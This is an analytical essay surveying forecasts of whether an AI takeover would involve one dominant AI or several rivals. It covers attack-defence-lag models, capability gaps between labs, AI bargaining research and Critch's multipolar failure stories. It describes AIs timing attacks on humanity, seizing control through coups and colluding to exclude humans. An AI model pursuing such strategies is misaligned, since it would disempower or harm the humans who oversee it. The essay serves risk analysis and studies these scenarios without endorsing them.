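Past firms may be a poor guide to how large a single AI could become. A company can't copy its best employee, but the owner of an AI can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Beren thinks AIs might also avoid the internal problems that limit the growth of firms and empires. People exchange roughly one word per second, while parts of an AI could share their internal states at terabytes per second. Copies with the same goals would also not need to police one another. In strategy games such as Civilization, where an empire has no selfish officials, the largest empire tends to keep pulling ahead unless the designers add artificial penalties for size.

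Hanson doubts that speed and numbers would be enough for one AI to dominate, because doubling the number of researchers would not necessarily double economic growth, and an AI would still have to try things out in a world that responds slowly. He also expects leaks and shared standards to help competitors keep up. Software is easy to copy, which helps the leading AI but also helps followers that steal or imitate it.

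Hanson's other comparison with firms is partly circular. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep today's organisations under control, and he asks why they couldn't do the same for AIs. But he accepts that they might fail against an AI stronger than the rest of the world, so the comparison is reassuring only if no AI gets that far ahead, which is the point in dispute.

The three growth transitions are a small sample, and they are less reassuring about the prospects of humans than about those of rival AIs. Industry spread to much of the world, but countries that industrialised early conquered many that did not. In Hanania's example of humans and chimpanzees, humans also moved ahead as a species without any one person ruling the rest. Both cases fit a future in which many AIs overtake humanity together.

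Hanson's method has had mixed results so far. In 2019, Hanson extrapolated from past progress and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. His view that progress would be spread over many projects has done better, since several companies are still close to the lead.

### Conquerors, coups and coalitions

People who expect a single dominant AI often cite small forces that conquered large regions, especially the Spanish in Mexico and Peru. These examples are a fair reply to Hanson's argument about 33 doublings, since the Spanish did not need to be as productive as the Aztecs to defeat them.

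Spain's conquests in the Americas are weaker evidence that one AI would defeat other AIs than that AI would defeat humans. Spain beat empires that had never seen its weapons, but it didn't subdue the other European powers, which had similar ones. Beren suggests that by the 17th and 18th centuries European states could run huge empires with few revolts or civil wars, and that coalitions of rivals were the main limit on them. If the leading AIs have similar abilities, they resemble Spain and its European rivals, and humans are more like the Aztecs.

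A small group can also win through a coup. Its leaders don't have to be stronger than the army if enough officers obey them. An AI that already ran a government's computers and weapons might take control in a similar way, with far less ability than all of humanity combined. But a successful coup usually captures only one country, so to become a singleton, the AI would also have to capture the other powerful states or defeat them and their AIs.

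Beren doubts that a small lead would keep growing, mainly because rivals can form coalitions against the leader. In multiplayer strategy games, people unite against a player they see pulling ahead, and Beren finds that such games often settle into two evenly matched alliances. A leading AI might likewise be able to beat any one rival but not several at once. Beren concludes that a singleton is very unlikely in the medium term if no AI gains a decisive advantage while improving itself, but gives no probability and calls confident predictions foolhardy.

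Games are a limited guide because players usually start as equals and only relative success counts. AIs could have goals other than outdoing their rivals, and might agree to share resources in proportion to their power. Beren also describes how one AI could dominate without conquering its rivals. If it kept them from launching spacecraft for long enough, it could end up with almost the whole reachable universe while they survived on Earth.

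### Many early AIs, or many specialists

A computational physicist has argued that early AIs would get in one another's way. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips is a danger to humans, but also to an AI that wants to fill it with pencils. Even the next version of the same AI could be an enemy if its developers have changed its goals. Each AI must therefore decide whether to attack now, while it is weak, or later, when it has more rivals. The physicist's model amounts to a simple formula:

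chance of final victory = P(t) ÷ N(t)

P(t) is the chance of defeating humanity at time t, and N(t) is the number of competing AIs, adjusted for their strength. In one example, P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by half each year. The AI should then wait about 6.6 years, until P reaches 100%. By then it has the equivalent of about 15 competitors, counting itself, and a 7% chance of winning in the end. If P instead grows by half each year and N doubles, the AI's chance of winning falls from 1% to 0.24% after five years, so it should attack at once. The physicist expects such premature attacks to fail and to make humans aware of the danger.

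These figures are illustrations. The physicist gives no probability for a single winner and instead assumes that only one goal can win in the end. If the AIs in the model defeat humanity, they then fight until one is left, so a multipolar struggle ends with a singleton.

The physicist also doubts that the AIs could cooperate first. In an invented example, two AIs get 50 points each if both wait. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10, and if both attack, each gets 20. Each AI always does better by attacking, but only by one point if the other waits. A small penalty for attacking would therefore make waiting the better choice as long as the other AI also waited. A commenter suggested that the AIs could avoid the war by adopting a compromise goal.

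In a second essay, the physicist argues that a general AI would lose to a group of specialists, just as the world's best triathlete would lose a relay against the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. The essay includes a story in which each AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to dominate the world, but that number is fictional. A commenter who also stressed specialisation estimated the annual probability of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in a million. That estimate doesn't cover an AI that rules without killing everyone.

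The triathlete is a doubtful comparison, because training one body for swimming limits how well it can run. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and Beren thinks abilities vary much less within an AI than within a person. Specialisation also doesn't rule out a unified takeover, because a manager AI that controlled a thousand obedient specialist AIs would still count as one side.

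### More than 30% for endless competition

Another essay gives a probability of more than 30% that competition will keep shaping the values of AIs "with at least some strength, indefinitely". The essay contrasts this with two futures in which values stop changing. In one, a single AI takes over, and in the other, many AIs design successors that share their values perfectly.

The argument is that an AI is at a disadvantage if it insists on passing on its exact values, because it must check every successor carefully before giving it power. An AI that accepts any powerful successor can redesign and copy itself more freely, so it may spread faster. The first AI could compete just as hard now and pursue its real values later, but it would have to keep those values intact through a long series of redesigns. The analogy given is with countries that gained lasting influence by founding colonies,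 even though the colonies later broke away.

This 30% is different from the probability that no singleton forms. It could include some futures with a singleton, because the author thinks even a singleton would probably face competition among its own parts. The other 70% or less includes futures with many AIs whose values have stopped changing.

### No single winner and no takeover

In 2008 Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. If the group did get ahead, he said, the AIs could agree to exclude humans, who would be slow, defenceless and of no use to them. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. Hanson's argument is against a violent takeover, and it holds only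 if the AIs can't easily write new rules that leave humans out.

The writers who doubt that one AI will win disagree about what would happen to humans instead:

| Writer | View of a single dominant AI | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong commenter | 90% against a lasting one | Trade with AIs is more likely than violence |
| Hanson | Much less than 1% for the foom scenario | Artificial life eventually rules |
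| Computational physicist | Early AIs are unlikely to be capable of it | Humanity probably avoids extinction |
| Author of the essay on competition | More than 30% that competition never ends | AIs may replace humans, with perhaps 10% of the value of a future under human control |
| Beren | The necessary conditions seem unlikely to hold | Depends on how many AIs are aligned and whether defence is easier than attack |

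Hanson compares the rise of artificial life to each generation giving up control to the next. Even a slow and mostly peaceful transition would be an AI takeover if humans could no longer overrule the AIs. Hanson's low figure for foom is therefore compatible with a high probability of a multipolar takeover.

Writers who don't expect an AI takeover could still think that, if one happened, it would probably be by a single AI. For example, someone who gives a 1% probability to a takeover by one AI and 0.5% to a takeover by several rivals is 99% confident that no single AI will take over, but also thinks that if a takeover happens, there is a two-thirds chance it will be by a single AI.

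## A model based on attack, defence and delay

Much of the disagreement over whether a single AI would dominate is about whether a leader could use its head start to win before anyone caught up. *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft paper by the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, reduces this to comparing a few lengths of time. They ask how likely a single superintelligence is, assuming that at least one power-seeking AGI exists. This assumes less than a takeover, because such an AI could share human values or fail to gain power. They give no probability of their own, and all the numbers in the paper are examples.

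### When a rival survives

The simplest version of the model has two AIs, a leader and a follower. The lag is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Takeoff here ends when an AI is freely pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready. The leader always attacks and the follower always defends, both as soon as they can. A finished defence always works.

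The leader strikes once its takeoff time and its attack time have passed. The follower is safe once the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that both takeoffs take equally long, so takeoff time cancels out, and one AI wins if:

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the leader's attack takes 6 months from the end of its takeoff, and a follower's defence takes 4 months from the end of its own. A follower 1 month behind the leader finishes its defence after 5 months and survives. A follower 3 months behind would finish after 7 months, which is too late. The longest lag a follower can survive is therefore 2 months, the difference between the attack time and the defence time. If the lag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6 months, both AIs survive in one third of cases. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows how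 long one superintelligence would need to disable another.

The leader is certain to win if either the defence or the lag alone takes longer than an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to get a minimum probability of a single winner without exact times. The formula itself favours neither outcome, as two of their examples show. In one, somebody who expects a lag of months and attacks that take only days is 92% sure that at least one of the two conditions holds, and so must give a single winner a probability of at least 92%. In the other, the lag is about 15 units of time, an attack takes about 30 and a defence about 3, and the probability of a single winner is only 0.3%.

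Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defences take longer than attacks and that the lag will be longer than an attack, which would favour a single AI. They base the claim about defences on cybersecurity. Suppose a program has a hundred flaws and each side has the resources to find only one. The defender repairs one flaw, and the attacker will almost certainly find a different one. But a defender that can find and repair nearly all the flaws has the advantage. Superintelligent AIs would presumably put enormous effort into their own security, so experience with ordinary hacking may be a poor guide.

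Recent evidence from ordinary hacking favours attackers. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. However, the model had the fixes to work from, and breaking into a browser is much easier than permanently disabling a rival AI.

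### Letting the AIs choose

In the later versions of the model, the AIs decide whether to attack. The leader compares the value of peace with the average value of an attack, weighted by the chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It should attack if its chance of winning is above 50%. If retaliation or lost trade lowered the value of a failed attack to −100, the leader would need a chance above 80%. The follower should nearly always defend, because its worst outcome is being attacked without a defence.

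The next version lets either AI attack, defend or pursue other goals. A follower that attacks wins only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. In the example with a lag of 1 month, its attack would come after 7 months, and the leader could have a defence ready after 4. The follower would also have no defence if the leader struck first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the extra options make little difference, because the leader will still usually attack and the follower will usually defend.

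The most general version allows for many AIs, none of which knows for certain whether it is ahead. An AI that may be behind is less likely to win by attacking and more likely to need a defence. A leader with several rivals also has to beat all of them. Suppose there are three followers whose lags are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6 months. The leader has a two-thirds chance of beating any one of them but a 30% chance of beating all three, so the chance that more than one AI survives rises from 33% with one follower to 70% with three. It would be higher if the leader had to divide its resources among three attacks, and lower if the lags tended to be long or short together.

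Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humans would be safer with several superintelligences. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner has a 90% chance of being misaligned. Among many AIs, about a tenth would side with humans and could form coalitions to protect them, although humans might still die in a war between AIs. This argument works best if alignment varies from one AI to the next. If the leading AIs are all aligned or all misaligned, as Hubinger expects, having more of them doesn't give humans allies they would otherwise lack.

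If a takeover is less likely with several AIs than with one, the share of takeovers that involve several is smaller than the one-third chance that several survive. For example, if a takeover is 90% likely with one AI and 50% likely with several, Bayes' rule gives a share of about 22%. The 50% is invented, and the model can't be used to estimate it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say the model isn't suited to conflicts between AIs and humans, because humans have no takeoff and no lag.

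### How far apart developers are

The lag is the easiest input to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of model capability. Among models released between February and April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain.

The 3-point lead over Anthropic amounts to roughly six weeks to three months. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and at that rate 3 points take about three months. The best open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) were about 8 points behind the best closed ones, a gap Epoch AI puts at four months. By that measure, 3 points equal about six weeks.

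Several groups have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the four-month gap is slightly wider than in October 2025. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For each open release, the engineer Sebastian Raschka looked up how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. His results appear in a Japanese article, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

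Other measurements give longer gaps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

| What the comparison measures | Date | How far open-weight models are behind |
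|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General capability at release (Raschka) | December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
| Hacking (UK AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | After January 2025 | 4 to 6 months |
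| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | After January 2025 | 8 to 10 months |

The longer gap on private tests suggests that public ones overstate the ability of open-weight models. The figures for hacking are probably the most relevant to an attack on another AI, and a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In a British and American test of July 2026, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model tested, did so in none.

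With an attack time of six months and a defence time of four, the longest survivable lag is two months, so a follower four months behind would lose. The outcome among the leading companies is unclear, because the gap between them is somewhere from six weeks to three months. These gaps are between released models, and a company could have a much larger or smaller lead with its unreleased models. The gaps may also change before any AI is able to attack another.

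### Why a few months could matter more in a fast takeoff

A lead of a few months means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster, as in Beren's example of doubling times. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a four-month lead means handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. If progress became ten times as fast, the doubling time would be about 17 days, and the same lead would mean handling tasks about 150 times as long.

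In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to the present. His median guess in July 2026 was that Kimi K3 was six months behind the best closed models. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

It is harder to establish how much of this progress comes from AI speeding up AI research. Mozilla found that the task length for open-weight models doubles even faster, every 3.9 months. But such trends combine the help researchers get from AI with the effects of more chips, money and staff, so we can't use them to measure the speed-up from AI alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility of a tenfold acceleration, in which a century of progress takes a decade.

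Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of how a lead can become decisive. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point", after which it mostly improves itself, and another three months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover point. In the simple model this acceleration makes no difference, because a finished defence works against any attacker, however intelligent. It is hard to believe that a defence would be so reliable, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter again if the chance of winning depended on relative ability.

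The speed of AI research can matter even in the simple model, because more capable AIs may need less time to attack and defend. If the lag stays between 0 and 6 months, the original example changes as follows:

| Speed of attack and defence | Attack time | Defence time | Longest lag a follower survives | Chance that both AIs survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | 33% |
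| Twice as fast | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 17% |
| Ten times as fast | 18 days | 12 days | 6 days | 3% |

An example in the paper shows the same effect in reverse. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader just wins. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence each take 50% longer (150 and 75) while the lag stays at 51, the follower survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting AIs' access to resources as one way to make a multipolar outcome more likely.

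The table assumes that only the lag stays the same. If followers could rent or copy the leader's AI and use it in their own research, the lag might shrink as well. If all three times became ten times shorter, the chance that both AIs survive would return to 33%. The speed-up could also help attack more than defence, or the reverse. In the original example, halving only the defence time raises the chance to 67%, and halving only the attack time lowers it to zero.

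*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) gives a reason the leader's advantage might shrink. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down first and its rivals catch up in ability. A fast takeoff therefore favours a single AI most if progress keeps accelerating for longer than the lag between the leader and its rivals.

### Alliances, theft, governments and deals

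In the model, every AI defends itself alone. If two followers could share the work and finish a defence in 2 months, they would survive as long as they were less than 4 months behind the leader. An AI that had already secured itself might also protect slower ones, as in the coalitions that Beren expects to form against a leader. But the leader could also form an alliance and use it to defeat the remaining AIs.

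Stealing the leader's weights could suddenly shorten a follower's lag. In the original example, a follower 5 months behind would lose, but it would survive if the theft left it only 1 month behind. However, a stolen copy may have the same weaknesses as the original, so that one attack works on both. It may also have the same goals, in which case a takeover by both could still be unified. Another way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude explains part of Kimi K3's performance, but far from all of it.

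Governments could lengthen or shorten the lag. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a country with a large lead could use its AI to interfere with its rivals' AI development. It also expects China to monitor American progress closely and to be good at espionage. Rivals might also sabotage the leader. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises the deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, under which great powers would threaten to attack one another to enforce limits on AI, and recommends mutual restraint instead.

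Fear of a single winner can affect the number of competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that believing the first country to build AGI could dominate the world may set off a race between the United States and China, though China does not yet seem determined to race. A race could keep the lag short but would give developers less time to make their AIs safe.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that AIs can't avoid a fight by bargaining, because the leader could break its promises later. If AIs could make reliable deals, a takeover might involve several AIs that coexist and trade, or a single AI formed by a merger, as in *AI 2027*.

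The simple model gives both AIs the same attack and defence times, but an aligned AI might be slower because it has to respect more constraints. If an aligned follower needed 5 months to defend itself instead of 4, the longest lag it could survive would fall from 2 months to 1. Misaligned AIs would then make up a larger share of the survivors than of the AIs that developers built.

### Scenarios that nobody considered

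An estimate based on a list of scenarios can also be wrong because the list is incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this objection in a reply to "AI Survival Stories", Goldstein's paper with Cappelen and Hawthorne. The paper lists four ways humanity could survive: AI stops improving for technical reasons, people stop its development, AIs turn out to be aligned, or humans can detect and disable dangerous ones. The probability of a catastrophe is the product of the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

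Dung points out that humans might also survive because many powerful AIs, some or all of them misaligned, keep one another in check. The list of ways to survive could count this under human oversight, but only if people remember it when they choose their numbers. For example, if each of the four items on the list has a 70% chance of failing, the probability of a catastrophe is 24%. If someone had overlooked the balance between AIs, and the last number should have been 50%, the correct answer would be 17%. Omissions from a list of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe instead make the total too low. Dung therefore recommends using the list of ways to survive for an upper limit and the list of ways to cause a catastrophe for a lower one.

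Omitting scenarios can make the estimated share of takeovers that would be multipolar too high or too low. Suppose a forecaster gives a total of 6% to routes by which a single AI could take over and 2% to routes by which rival AIs could, so the multipolar share is 25%. If the forecaster has missed multipolar routes with a total probability of 4%, the share should be 50%, but if the missing 4% belongs to takeovers by a single AI, it should be about 17%. Adding a category for everything else doesn't solve the problem, because people can't judge the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined. The same problem affects the 25% that respondents to the 2021 survey gave to "other" scenarios.

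Longterm Wiki gives a probability of 8% to an unaligned singleton and 6% to multi-agent conflict. The page describes these numbers as model parameters, and no survey or other elicitation of people's beliefs supports them.

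## What organisations concerned with AI conflict say

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research group that tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI, especially "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). Most of its research is about conflict and cooperation between powerful AIs. Its main publications explain how such conflict could happen but don't estimate its probability, so they offer no better-founded alternative to Longterm Wiki's 6% for multi-agent conflict. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who worries more about competition than about war, has published percentages.

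### Open questions and assumptions

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out CLR's research plans as of January 2020. Clifton thought that one dominant actor seemed safer at first sight than several, because it would have nobody left to fight, but he suspected that the full answer was more complicated, as it has been for great powers. He lists the likelihood of each distribution of power among the questions CLR wants to understand, and asks whether AI will improve in sudden jumps, which might favour a single winner. The "actors" could also be states or companies using narrow AI tools, so even a firm estimate of how power would be distributed would not have been a probability of AI takeover.

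In March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk published an overview of its work on interactions between several AIs. The writer judges, in words rather than as a number, that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is "more likely than many longtermists appreciate". (Longtermists are people who give great weight to the distant future.) The writer acknowledges that some very smart people disagree, then assumes the chance is high enough to worry about.

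We can't convert that judgement into a number. The same words could have come from someone who put the chance at 2% and believed most longtermists put it at 0.5%, or from someone who put it at 30% and believed they put it at 10%. The judgement also covers conflict between obedient AIs. Of the five causes of conflict in the overview, only a lack of interest in agreement, or a wish to harm others, suggests that developers failed to align an AI. The others, such as misjudging a rival's strength, could cause a war between AIs that obey their owners.

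DiGiovanni's more recent *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) assumes, rather than forecasts, that there are two AIs, Alice and Bob, with something to divide. Many of its examples, including legal settlements and the allocation of computing power, could also happen with humans firmly in charge. In another example, which is closer to a takeover by rival AIs, the two AIs negotiate over the written principles for a successor that they train together.

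The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as ways in which interactions between AIs can go wrong. Collusion matters for the number of AIs in a takeover because AIs that colluded closely enough against humans would be acting as one.

### From several AIs to a failed bargain

A war between AIs that have taken over requires several AIs with different goals to hold power, to have a serious dispute, and to fail to reach a deal. With invented numbers, if there is a 40% chance that several AIs hold power, a 75% chance that they then have a serious dispute, and a 10% chance that bargaining then fails, the chance of war is 3%. Estimates of 5%, 75% and 80% also give 3%, although they make it very unlikely that several AIs hold power. We therefore can't infer much about the probability of a multipolar takeover from a probability of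 conflict, except that the takeover must be at least as likely as the conflict if the conflict is between AIs that have taken over.

Research on human wars gives a reason to expect bargaining to usually succeed. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-developed the model of attack and defence, writes that "most conflicts do not end in war". War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is normally some way of dividing it that both would prefer to fighting.

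For example, suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war is worth 50 to the stronger AI and 30 to the weaker one. Any deal that gives the stronger AI between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

Clifton summarises three standard explanations, from the political scientist James Fearon, of why rational opponents sometimes fight anyway:

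- **They disagree about who would win.** If the stronger AI thinks it has an 80% chance and the weaker one thinks it has a 60% chance, they will insist on at least 70 and 50, and there is only 100 to divide. They could compare evidence, but each gains by exaggerating its strength.
- **They can't trust each other to keep a deal.** Suppose the stronger AI is improving so quickly that by next year it would win 95% of the time. It could then tear up the agreement and take almost everything. The weaker AI may prefer to fight now, while war is still worth 30 to it.
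- **They can't divide what they are fighting over.** Both might want sole control of something that is useless in pieces.

The third explanation, that the stakes can't be divided, seems the weakest. Robert Powell, another political scientist, pointed out that the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. In the example, the stronger AI would have a 60% chance of getting everything, and each side would keep the 10 it would lose by fighting. Gatlen's lottery between Agent-5 and its Chinese rival uses the same idea. Both lotteries have the same weakness, because somebody has to make the loser accept the result, which turns the problem of indivisible stakes into another problem of trust.

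Goldstein argues that disagreements about strength and rapid shifts in power are especially likely between AIs and humans. Human armies can also limit a war by sparing cities and civilians, but AIs may have neither, so the two sides may lack an obvious limit that both would respect. These arguments apply only partly to a war between AIs. Two AIs might both have data centres to protect and could agree to spare them, but power could shift just as fast between AIs as between AIs and humans.

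A lot depends on whether AIs can bind themselves to keep their promises. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed in their model that they can't. CLR takes seriously the possibility that they can, for example by handing a decision to a successor whose instructions the other side can check. This would solve the problem of broken deals, but the AIs could bind themselves to demands that can't both be met. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time for each to verify what the other has done, both may commit before either finds out that the demands are incompatible. An AI could instead promise to back down if the demands clash, but that would give its rival a reason to demand more.

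Clifton compares this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, as long as the other driver hasn't done the same. Being able to watch each other might help AIs avoid this kind of crash, but it might also encourage them to commit early, because a commitment only influences a rival that can see it.

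A little experimental evidence suggests that AIs from different developers could fail to agree. CLR's 2021 overview reports an experiment with LOLA, an algorithm that learns to play games while taking into account how its opponent learns. AIs trained separately with LOLA still did well together in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. They often did badly in a game in which both players want to go to a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, because each had learned its own idea of a reasonable outcome. AIs built by rival companies could have the same problem, but unlike these simple programs, they could talk to each other. The experiment is evidence that this failure can happen, but weaker evidence of how often it would.

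### Safe Pareto improvements

Much of CLR's current work aims to make failed bargains less destructive. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to the way AIs bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. The AIs don't have to agree on what a fair division is.

One kind is a surrogate goal, an idea Caspar Oesterheld developed at CLR with Tobias Baumann, who later co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. An AI that fears extortion adopts an extra goal, such as stopping anyone from pressing a certain harmless button. If it responds to threats to press the button just as it would to threats against what it originally cared about, a rival can threaten to press the button instead. If the rival then carries out the threat, nothing important is lost.

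Another kind is an agreement about what happens if negotiations fail. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs bargaining over the values of a common successor. One insists on half for its own values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They can both keep their demands but agree in advance that, if they can't settle, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. The bargaining still fails, but the result is less bad for both. Such an improvement doesn't necessarily make conflict rarer, and in the example it doesn't determine whether one AI or two is left at the end.

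AIs might refuse such an arrangement because they fear that a rival would demand more once failure became less harmful, much as people with insurance may take more risks. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), by Macé and colleagues, summarises a result showing that, under certain assumptions, AIs that can see clearly enough how the others will behave each have their own reasons to adopt strategies that avoid catastrophe. Each would then get at least as much as in the worst deal it could have reached by agreement.

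DiGiovanni agrees with critics that safe Pareto improvements "will likely be used by default", but thinks this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", because AIs or humans might rule them out by accident. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had already killed everyone who could approve. This judgement assumes that there are several AIs to bargain with each other. It gives some reason to expect less damage from failed bargains, but no evidence about whether several AIs will hold power.

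### Why the choice of work reveals little about the odds

CLR's choice of subject doesn't show that its researchers expect several AIs to hold power, because people can reasonably work on a future they think is unlikely if it would be harmful enough. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a future with 1 unit of harm and a 10% chance of one with 20 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the likely future and 2 units from the unlikely one.

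How much the work can reduce each probability also matters. Suppose a year of research could lower the probability of the unlikely future by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, but that of the likely one by only a hundredth, from 90% to 89.1%. The research would prevent 0.2 units of expected harm from the unlikely future and 0.009 from the likely one, about 1/22 as much.

In its overview, CLR describes conflict as one of the most plausible ways astronomical amounts of suffering could come about, and says that preventing it is more clearly important to people who give special weight to suffering than to other longtermists. CLR tentatively suggests that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing conflict and also getting everything else right, although preventing it may be harder if alignment has already failed. Very few people work on the problem. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements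 (SPI) Fundamentals* puts the total effort on safe Pareto improvements at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. All these reasons could hold for somebody who thought a single AI much more likely than several. Tomasik, who also writes mainly about reducing suffering, gives a 72% probability to an eventual singleton.

### Critch's multipolar failure

In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said that existential risk, by which he means human extinction, is "most likely to obtain through externalities" between AI systems that have different designers or different people behind them. An externality is a harm that falls mostly on others, like pollution from a car. Critch expected companies to work hard on making a single AI do what its user wants, because that is profitable. He was more worried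 about harms that are nobody's job to prevent, and compared them to a patient missing out on treatment because the doctor, the receptionist and the insurer each leave the paperwork to someone else. He gave no percentage in that part of the interview.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch published in March 2021, explains how such a failure could happen. Companies adopt software that does their managers' work and makes decisions faster, so other companies must follow or fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and other industries increasingly trade with one another, until they can operate without human suppliers or workers. Critch calls this network the "production web". Humans enjoy cheap goods, and countries with strict rules lose business to those with looser ones. By the time people are sure that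 the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too important to shut down. The machines then gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of the story to show that the outcome would be the same even if details changed, such as whether engineers lose their jobs before managers or whether banks automate along with everyone else. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. If he is right, aligning or shutting down one particular AI would achieve little, because competition would push another into its place. This is a stronger claim than saying that many AIs will exist. The stories make it plausible but don't establish it, and they don't include a determined effort by the leading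 governments to limit competition.

The competitors in these stories are sometimes human institutions and sometimes AIs:

| Story | Who competes | What happens | Takeover by rival AIs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production web | Companies run by people at first, later by software | Machines exhaust what humans need to live | Probably, if the companies' goals differ and none can overrule the rest |
| Three fast-growing software organisations | AIs | They divide the Earth and the space above it, and humans die out | Yes |
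| Flash war | Two states that rely on automatic or near-automatic retaliation | A false alarm starts a war that kills everyone | No, because no AI gains lasting power |

In the story of the three software organisations, the AIs don't fight. One is growing faster than the others, but they agree on borders to avoid a conflict and then fortify their own sectors. This is a multipolar takeover in which bargaining succeeds, at least within the story. The flash war is a catastrophic conflict without a takeover. Estimates of conflict between AIs would therefore include the flash war but not the three organisations, and the reverse should hold for estimates of multipolar takeover.

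### Critch's 35% and 50%

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch put the chance of extinction through an early loss of control, involving "one of the first few AGI systems", at about 35%. He added 50% for a slower route, in which people "gradually cede control of the Earth" to AGI and die out as a result. The total is 85%, which leaves a 15% chance of survival.

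Critch describes the second route as "multipolar, gradual, and effectively consensual" for at least a small fraction of humans. The 50% estimate for this route is one of the few published probabilities for a catastrophe that its author explicitly calls multipolar. The route accounts for 50 of the 85 percentage points, or 59%. On these figures, humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding extinction from an early loss of control, and if it does, the probability of the gradual route rises to 77% (50/65).

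The 59% may understate the share of takeovers that would involve rival AIs, because Critch doesn't limit the 35% for early loss of control to cases with a single AI. He explains in the comments, collected in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, that the 35% includes early losses of control that lead to extinction through automated industry. Some of those 35 points could therefore involve several AIs, and if 10 did, the multipolar share would be 71% (60/85).

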